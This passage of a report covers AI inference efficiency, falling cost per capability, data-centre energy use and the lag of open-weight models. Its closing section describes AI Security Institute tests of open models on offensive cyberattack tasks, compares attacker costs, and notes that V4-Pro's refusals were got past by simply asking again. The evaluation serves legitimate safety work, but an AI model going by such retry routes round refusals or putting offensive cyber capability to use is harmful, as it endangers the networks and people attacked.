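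Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, went further by building the weights into the circuits. An ordinary chip stores weights as data and can load another model's weights at any time. The Taalas HC1 has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B laid out in its transistors, so it never fetches them. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Bajic, reports that the chip writes 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, and uses a tenth of the power. In *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), CNX Software tried the public chatbot with ordinary questions and got 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second, which supports the claim about speed.

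A rough estimate also makes the claim about power plausible. Taalas lists a server with these chips at 2.5 kilowatts. Even if the whole server served only one user, at 17,000 tokens a second it would use about 0.15 joules per token. The method used earlier for the RTX 5090 gives about 1.3 joules for a 4-bit model of this size, nearly nine times as much. A single user of the HC1 can therefore get the kind of efficiency that otherwise requires a full batch, because the chip has no weight reads to split among users.

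The design makes the HC1 less flexible, since each chip can only ever run one model. Users can still choose the length of the context and add small sets of extra weights to adjust the model's behaviour. Taalas also compressed the weights to a mixture of three and six bits, which Bajic concedes made the answers somewhat worse. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, about 19 months before Taalas unveiled the chip. Taalas expects to shorten this delay to two months. According to CBINEWS, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change for a new model, and the next chip is meant for models of around 20 billion parameters. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips.

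In 2026 the HC1 is in limited commercial use as a demonstration product, available to customers through an online service. AMD thinks the idea has a future. According to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions.

### Computing inside memory, with pulses or with light

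Chips can also shorten the distance data travels by doing some of the arithmetic in memory. Such a chip multiplies numbers next to the cells that store them, or uses the cells' electrical properties to multiply them, and sends out only the results. Masthan Ali and colleagues report one design, based on ordinary memory chips, with 21.9 times the energy efficiency of its baseline, and another that cut the energy of a TPU's matrix units by a factor of 27.3.

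A large efficiency gain in one component can save much less energy across a complete machine. If the matrix units used 30% of a chip's energy, making them 27 times as efficient would save only 29% of the total. Of the 16 hardware-only studies in the review, only five measured energy, accuracy and speed together. Memory manufacturers and start-ups have built early products, but the accelerators that run most AI services in 2026 still keep their main memory separate from their arithmetic.

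Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each unit sends a brief pulse only after it has received enough signals, so a network uses little energy when few of its units are active at once. Today's language models suit these chips poorly because they use every active weight for every token, which leaves few units idle. Developers would have to redesign the models to get most of the benefit.

Optical chips represent numbers as the brightness or phase of light, and multiply them by passing beams through components that dim or combine them. The multiplication takes very little energy, but the chip also uses energy to convert numbers between electrical signals and light, and to fetch the weights from electronic memory. Data centres already use light for the easier job of carrying data between machines. Neuromorphic and optical processors remain mostly in laboratories and specialised uses, and neither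 runs a major language model service. Their reported gains usually come from small networks or single operations, so they are a poor guide to the energy a chatbot uses per answer.

The Z1 chip from Extropic, another start-up, has units that flip randomly between two states with adjustable odds. The chip averages many flips to get a number. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims more than 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs for models that the company designed for this hardware. The proposed system would split the work between the Z1 and conventional processors, so its total energy saving also depends on how much of the work the conventional processors do. Existing open-weight models would not run on the Z1 without changes.

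### Models that need less fetching

Model designers can save energy on chips that people already own. In a mixture-of-experts model, they divide much of the network into blocks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and the chip skips the rest. Masthan Ali and colleagues report that TokenPowerBench found Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two experts per token, needed one-third to one-half as much energy per token as conventional models of similar accuracy. When Yang and Armour ran one request at a time on their eight-GPU server, energy per token ranged from 9.8 joules for a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token to 33 joules for a conventional model with 70 billion.

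Mixture-of-experts models must hold every expert in memory, which limits who can run them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs about 14 GB and runs on a gaming card, but gpt-oss-120b needs 65 GB even though it uses only 5 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and needs 160 GB. Cheaper memory would help private users of these models more than faster arithmetic would.

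Distillation starts with a small "student" model and trains it to reproduce a large "teacher" model's outputs for many prompts. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, lists distillation with quantisation and pruning (removing the least useful parts of a network) as the main ways to compress a model. DeepSeek used distillation to pass on the skills of its R1 reasoning model to open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

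At the same precision, a 7-billion-parameter student model reads a tenth as much data per token as a 70-billion-parameter teacher model. The student usually lacks some of the teacher's abilities, especially on subjects its training prompts didn't cover. A basic version of distillation needs only the teacher's written answers, so someone can distil a closed model without obtaining its weights.

Speculative decoding keeps the large model but reads its weights less often. It works like this:

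1. A small draft model quickly writes the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them in one pass, as it would read a prompt.
3. The software keeps the tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects.
4. The large model supplies the next token itself, and the draft model starts again from there.

Suppose the 15 GB model is paired with a 0.5 GB draft model. The card reads the draft model's weights four times to propose four tokens, then reads the large model's weights once to check them. If the large model accepts three and replaces the fourth, the card has read 17 GB to produce four tokens, or 4.25 GB per token instead of 15. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the text is as good as the large model's own, because the draft model only proposes tokens.

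Actual savings are smaller and depend on how often the draft model predicts the next tokens correctly. Masthan Ali and colleagues report that one version of the method cut energy use by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, and that another used 23.6% less energy than ordinary speculative decoding. Commercial services use speculative decoding, but it suits a private user better because checking the extra tokens occupies arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In a busy data centre those units are already in use, so each rejected token wastes computation that could have gone to other work.

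Users can also compress the stored context. Basta cites work in which 4-bit entries cut its memory use two- to threefold for long conversations. Sixteen conversations of 8,192 tokens, which took 17 GB in the earlier example, would then need 6 to 8.5 GB and fit on a 32 GB card beside 15 GB of weights. Masthan Ali and colleagues report that one system with 4-bit weights and 4-bit stored context used up to 30% less energy per token. Another design restricts parts of the model to recent context, so each token requires less reading. It used 8.7 to 10 times less energy per output token and lost less than 1% of its accuracy, although few other results in the review come close to that saving.

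### Who gains from each method

Large operators can use nearly all these methods, plus some that depend on their size. Besides batching, they can process prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, so that each group has hardware suited to its work. Masthan Ali and colleagues describe a system, Splitwise, that handled 2.35 times as many requests this way within the same cost and power budgets. Operators can also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, which reduced energy use by 31% in one of the reviewed experiments. A private user could do this too, but would need memory for both models.

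Anyone with a graphics card can lower its power limit. In two experiments from the same review, this cut the energy per answer by 22 to 35%, and in one of them the model ran only 5 to 8% slower. The table lists each method under the group that gains most from it.

| Method | In commercial use in 2026? | What decides who gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Spreads by download or a change of settings** | | |
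| 8-bit and 4-bit weights | Yes, widely | Smaller files fit on machines that people already own |
| Distilled models | Yes, widely | Anyone can copy an open-weight student |
| Small mixture-of-experts models | Yes | One card can hold all the experts |
| Speculative decoding | Yes | A single user has idle arithmetic units to spare |
| Compressed stored context | Yes | Longer conversations fit on the same card |
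| Lower power limit | Yes | The owner changes one setting |
| **Needs a new chip** | | |
| 4-bit matrix units | Yes, including in gaming cards | Buyers get them when they replace a card |
| All weights in on-chip memory | Yes, from a few suppliers | One model needs many chips or a very large one |
| One model's weights built in | As a demonstration service | The manufacturer chooses the model |
| Computing inside memory | Early products | Mainstream accelerators do not yet work this way |
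| Neuromorphic and optical processors | Not for major language models | Models or hardware still need substantial changes |
| **Mainly favours large data centres** | | |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, widely | Expensive accelerators contain most of it |
| Very large mixture-of-experts models | Yes | The full model needs a server's memory |
| Large batches | Yes, widely | The operator needs many simultaneous requests |
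| Separate machines for prompts and answers | Yes | The operator needs enough work for both groups |
| Routing between small and large models | Yes | Several models have to stay loaded |

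## How fast is the cost falling, and does total energy use fall too?

The cost of a fixed task falls each year on every common measure, but the measured rates range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year because researchers hold different things fixed. Total energy use has still risen. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

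### Accuracy per watt and per joule

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues asked how much of today's AI use could move to private machines. They collected about a million single-turn queries (one question, one reply). About 500,000 were real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 were reasoning problems, and 38,500 came from two academic exams. For each year, they paired a leading local machine with a leading local model of at most 20 billion active parameters.

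| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Machine | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Successful answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power implied by the results | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |
| Accuracy per kilowatt | 0.79 | 1.80 | 4.18 |

Better models increased the number of successful answers by a factor of 3.1, and better hardware cut power draw by a factor of 1.7, which together give the 5.3-fold gain mentioned earlier.

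Accuracy per watt, however, ignores how long an answer takes, because power is a rate. Suppose two machines are equally accurate, but one draws 100 watts for ten seconds per answer and the other draws 200 watts for two seconds. The first has twice the accuracy per watt but uses 1,000 joules per answer, while the second uses 400. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which is more relevant to the energy used per answer. It improved 18-fold. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9, because newer machines finish sooner as well as drawing less power.

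The 71.3% also depends on the standard for success and the type of query. For chat prompts, an answer succeeded if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A closed frontier model might have done better. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. The paper's highest figure, 88.7% of all queries, assumes that someone picks the best of more than 20 local models for each query, which a user can't do reliably without already knowing which answer is right.

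The researchers ran one request at a time and counted only the accelerator's power. This suits a comparison of private machines but leaves out the data centre's main advantage, which is processing many requests together. Running 64 requests together on data-centre hardware raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold. They report that the broad patterns also hold on multi-step tasks, but the 71.3% figure applies only to single replies.

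### Energy per prompt

Google has measured the energy use of its Gemini app at full scale. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, including idle machines and cooling, which was 33 times less than a year earlier. The 0.24 Wh figure is close to an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes as less energy than a light bulb uses in five minutes.

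Google's 33-fold drop compares the same app a year apart. Over that year the company changed the models behind the app, and users may have changed what they asked, so the drop doesn't measure how much less energy the same answer takes. The figures are also medians, so they don't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use.

### Price for a fixed score

There is more data on prices, because companies publish them. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and looked for the cheapest later model that did at least as well. The table gives examples from Epoch AI's data, which ends in early 2025.

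| Score to match | First price per million tokens | Later price | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 on general knowledge (43.9%) | $60, November 2021 | $0.07, October 2024 | about 860-fold in 35 months |
| GPT-4 on general knowledge (86%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.18, February 2025 | about 210-fold in 23 months |
| GPT-4 on graduate-level science (33%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | about 310-fold in 21 months |
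| GPT-4o on graduate-level science (53%) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | about 63-fold in 7 months |

Epoch AI fitted trend lines to such data and found yearly declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold. The 900-fold figure deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it matches the trend for the last row, which extends seven months of data on four models to a full year. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will persist. The science test is also multiple choice with four options, so GPT-4's 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a small model can match that score without matching GPT-4 in much else.

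Price per token is also misleading when newer models write more tokens per answer. The price of running the whole test is a better measure, and Gundlach and colleagues used it to get their five- to tenfold yearly decline. They also cite work on the cost of one correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on AIME, a school competition with harder problems.

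*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, based on prices for hundreds of models. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. They halved every 1.10 years within the economy tier and every 1.55 years within the middle tier. These price trends don't capture improvements in quality within a tier, and this year's economy model can be much better than last year's.

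### Computation for a fixed capability

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined results from many benchmarks into one scale of capability to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. This affects who can build a model. People who download finished weights benefit only indirectly, when developers use the savings to release better models.

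Converted to yearly rates, the estimates compare as follows.

| Source | Quantity | What stays fixed | Yearly improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Intelligence per Watt* | Accuracy per watt | A set of single-turn queries | 2.3-fold |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Energy per prompt | The Gemini app | 33-fold, in one year |
| Epoch AI | Price per token | A test score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a test | A test score | 5- to 10-fold |
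| Du | Price per token | A tier of the market | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation | A level of capability | About 6-fold |

### Why price, energy and computation move apart

Energy per token can fall while the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Storing weights in four bits instead of 16 doesn't change the number of operations per token, but *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as industrial production, gives about 3.5 joules per token for a model of around 65 billion parameters at 16 bits and 1.2 joules at four. These figures come from separate studies with different set-ups, so the ratio is only approximate.

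The price of tokens can change while the energy used to produce them barely does, because electricity is a small part of the price. At 3.5 joules per token, a million tokens take about one kilowatt-hour, which costs 12 cents at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, sold for $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The rest of the price covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is gross margin, while Kimi's developer sells close to cost. Competition could therefore halve OpenAI's prices without reducing the energy used per token.

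Scarcity can raise the price of tokens even while the energy needed to produce each one falls. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to grow about tenfold a year, although the evidence for this is indirect. If the gap persists, Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive despite more efficient chips. Its examples from early 2026 were of rationing, such as Anthropic reducing users' quotas at busy hours. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, which also suggests that scarcity will continue.

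Ordinary users may hardly notice such a squeeze, because the price of last year's capability can keep falling. Kimi K2.6 roughly equals GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on Epoch AI's scale of overall capability. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored eight points higher than Kimi K2.6 and cost 7.5 times as much per output token.

*Position* also offers a formula for what limits a data centre's output:

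tokens per second = the smaller of (operations per second ÷ operations per token) and (watts ÷ joules per token), multiplied by the share of capacity in use.

Suppose a hypothetical site has chips that can do a billion billion operations a second, and runs a model that needs 100 billion operations per token. The chips could produce 10 million tokens a second. But if the site has 10 megawatts for its computers and each token takes two joules, the power supply allows only 5 million. If engineers then halve the energy per token, the site can double its output on the same power. With customers waiting, the operator will probably do so, and the electricity bill will stay the same.

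### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the table's hypothetical example, energy per answer falls tenfold and total energy starts at 100 units.

| Change in use | Total energy afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 10 |
| Rises threefold | 30 |
| Rises tenfold | 100 |
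| Rises thirtyfold | 300 |

If the energy and price per unit of computing fall together, total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Total energy use stays level if each 1% fall in price raises demand by about 1%. If demand rises by about 1.5% instead, a tenfold fall in price increases demand about thirtyfold, and total energy use roughly triples.

Growth in use can quickly cancel even large energy savings. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, sending the easier ones to small models on Apple computers and the rest to a large model in a data centre. When the software choosing between models was right 80% of the time, this setup used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. The saving would disappear if there were 2.8 times as many queries. The IEA says that major model providers reported that their active users tripled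 in a year.

Not all of the growth in use is rebound, though, because some of those users would have come anyway as the models improved or their employers started paying for them. Nobody has measured how much AI people would use today if an answer still took as much energy as it did in 2023. The available data can show whether total use grew faster than efficiency, but they can't separate the effects of lower costs and better models.

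### Longer answers, agents and the total

The kinds of tasks AI does have changed, as well as the number. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Some of this extra energy goes to reasoning, as with the model described earlier that used 23 times as much energy per answer on hard problems.

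A few heavy tasks can raise the mean energy per prompt far above the median. Suppose 99 prompts out of 100 use 0.24 Wh each, and the other is an agent's task that uses a thousand times as much. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 2.6 Wh, 11 times as high. Google's total energy use can therefore rise even as its median energy per prompt falls.

Agents also get fewer tokens out of the same chips because they work with long contexts. Epoch AI calculated that if all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, which long coding sessions can reach, they could generate only 500 million.

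Even so, the number of tokens keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, both Google's volume and an estimate for all providers have grown about tenfold a year. For China, *Position* cites reports of about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, roughly 1,000 times the level of early 2024. If energy per token had fallen tenfold in each of those two years, total energy use would still have risen tenfold. Token counts usually include prompts, which take little energy to process, so they overstate the growth in energy use.

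Hardware sales provide a second check. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, mentioned earlier, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the new chips also brought the usual 40% yearly gain in operations per joule, running all the hardware at the same intensity would take about 1.9 times as much power. Each unit of power would then support about 2.5 times as much agent work. This calculation is rough because the 40% applies to leading chips and older ones stay in service, but it suggests that power demand almost doubled even though efficiency improved quickly.

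Electricity statistics also show data centres' total energy use rising. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, after five years of 12% annual growth. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres accounted for roughly a twelfth of that year's growth in global electricity demand.

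Electricity use has risen much less than the number of tokens, so efficiency has clearly held it down. Simple chat explains little of the rise. The IEA calculates that AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional web search. If each task in AI-focused data centres took a tenth of the energy while their total electricity use rose 50%, the number of tasks must have risen 15-fold. A threefold rise in users leaves a factor of five to explain. More frequent and heavier use would explain part of the remainder, as would training and research, which also run in these data centres. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

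Forecasters expect total energy use to keep rising. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, with consumption in AI-focused ones tripling. By November its figure was roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The difference is too small to call a new trend. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but it sees room for more afterwards.

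### More small operators and larger sites

These trends match the access and performance effects described earlier. More people can afford a fixed capability, while the leading companies spend their savings on more computing. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the company's spending is growing fourfold a year.

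Individual sites are growing too, so efficiency has not made the leading operators harder to find. In an earlier summary, Epoch AI listed a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre. It had 1.1 gigawatts of power and the capacity of about 700,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, the current largest, has more than twice that capacity. The IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months.

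Small operators barely affect the same statistics. If a million people each ran an RTX 5090 at full power for an hour a day, the cards would use about 0.2 TWh a year, or 0.04% of what data centres used in 2025. A government that monitors electricity demand can follow the construction of frontier data centres reasonably well, but it would not notice a million new private users.

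## Who can run a capable model, and on what machine?

Running an open-weight model requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. In late 2026, the smallest useful models fit on a phone, and the largest need a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### Five classes of machine

The table lists one strong open-weight model for each class of machine. Prices and power figures are approximate, except those for the gaming card. Better models appear every few months.

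| Machine | Memory | Price | Power at full load | A strong model that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | 8–16 GB, shared with other apps | $500–1,000 | A few watts | Gemma 4 E2B, about 1.5 GB |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | Under $2,500 in 2025 | 575 W | Qwen3.8-27B, about 14 GB at 4 bits |
| Workstation with two 96 GB cards | 192 GB | $20,000 | 1.2 kW | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 160 GB |
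| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | $300,000 | 10 kW | Kimi K2.6, about 500 GB at 4 bits |
| Rack with 72 of Nvidia's latest accelerators | About 20 TB | $4 million | 130 kW | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 1.4 TB at 4 bits |

For phones, Intelligibberish (2026), a website that follows open models, reports that Google's Gemma 4 E2B writes over 60 tokens a second on small devices. For gaming cards, NVIDIA describes Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, as sized for a single GPU. Meta's Muse Glimmer, another recent model, has 30 billion parameters and is meant for the same kind of machine. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* estimates that a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 26.3 GB at six bits per weight, leaving less than 6 GB of the card's 32 GB for the stored context. A model of that size is close to the largest the card can run comfortably.

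The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, writes that the weights take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and that a single consumer machine has practically no chance of running the model. Nvidia's newest eight-chip servers have about 2.3 TB of memory, so the 4-bit version would fit on one.

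Moving down a class of machine reduces ability as well as speed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek's R1 and smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which fits on a gaming card, scored 72.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough for any recent phone, scored 28.9%. A good distilled model can therefore keep most of the original's skill on a gaming card, but much less on a phone.

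People who cannot afford a large machine can use the biggest open models through any company that hosts them. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations serve the model on their own hardware. Users of such a service depend on the host instead of the developer.

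### The cost of training a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the access and performance effects as a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, converts the money into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, converts the operations into performance:

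p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed *p* costs less (the access effect) and a fixed *i* buys more (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues trace how an unnamed "Capability X" reaches three kinds of actor: a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a mid-sized company, and an individual or small research group. Suppose training a model with X costs $1 billion at first, and the three actors can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000 respectively. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, the cost of X falls to about a ninth of its previous level each year. The table shows how much effective computing each actor can afford, as a multiple of what X requires.

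| | At the start | After 2.1 years | After 5.3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of training X | $1 billion | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Large investor | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Mid-sized company | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Individual | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Everyone gets X eventually, but the large investor keeps its hundredfold advantage over the mid-sized company throughout.

In the model, budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from new techniques. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and both changes favour the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later, and frontier companies now keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. Performance ceilings, however, can let smaller actors catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra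 spending on that task would barely improve results.

### What changes when the weights are public

The third assumption is that actors can use only the models they train themselves. This no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. In the example, if the mid-sized company publishes its model after 2.1 years, the individual can have X that same day, provided the model fits on a machine they can buy or rent. That is more than three years sooner than if they had to spend $10,000 training their own.

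The individual must now wait until a developer that can train X chooses to publish it, and then until a version fits on their own machine. Only one developer needs to publish it. Memory is usually the limit on the individual's machine, so they may have to wait until somebody produces a smaller model that does the same job.

The performance effect also applies to running a model, and the owner of a machine may benefit without spending anything more. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 in 2025 could run gpt-oss-20b that August and Qwen3.8-27B a year later on the same card. Large operators still have an advantage, though. Pilz and colleagues note that even where performance has reached a ceiling, leaders can run more copies of a model, or faster ones, which would help them defend against misuse.

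### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag by finding how many months earlier the best closed model reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements. The most detailed one on cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the UK government.

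| Comparison | Date | Lag behind the closed frontier | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capability | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
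| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI based the gaming-card figure on a comparison of frontier models with models small enough to run on an RTX 5090. It used two knowledge and science tests, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' votes. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the index, and OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, a lag of just under eight months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

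Data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's combined scale of ability. A model of that size fits on the card at six bits or fewer per parameter. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored higher, at 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. The Qwen score could be anywhere from 141 to 151, and compressing the model to fit the card might lower it slightly. Still, the estimate gives no sign that the lag for gaming cards has shrunk.

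On the same index, the best open-weight models in October 2025 were on average three months and about 7 points behind the best closed ones. The averages for 2026, as of May, were four months and 8 points. The lag varies by model. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges around these scores overlap, so a change from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is growing.

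The lag was longer in the early years of chatbots. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, found that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended such a trend to predict when the lag would reach zero. A month before the predicted date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well their agents do in real users' sessions, but it was only 13th among all models.

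All these lags are measured in retrospect. A four-month lag means that today's best open model resembles the best closed model of four months ago. It does not guarantee that today's best closed model will have an open equivalent in four months, particularly if that model is an unusually large advance.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

AISI ran two kinds of test on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI thought each might be the strongest at cyberattacks when it came out.

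The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person usually needs to do them: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models again did about as well as the same older models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

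The second kind of test uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack in one range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines on a company's network. AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

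The headline lag of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2. V4-Pro's lag on the cyber range was longer than seven months, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the cyber frontier at release. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

Both open models were cheaper than their closed counterparts at the developers' advertised prices.

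| Open model | Closed model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run | Cost per narrow task that both solved every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

For the price of one range run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. More attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid a different price. Someone with their own server would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

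AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-protected company. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also did not adapt its set-up to get the best out of the open models, which would make the lag look too long. Safeguards made little difference, since AISI simply asked again when V4-Pro refused some tasks.

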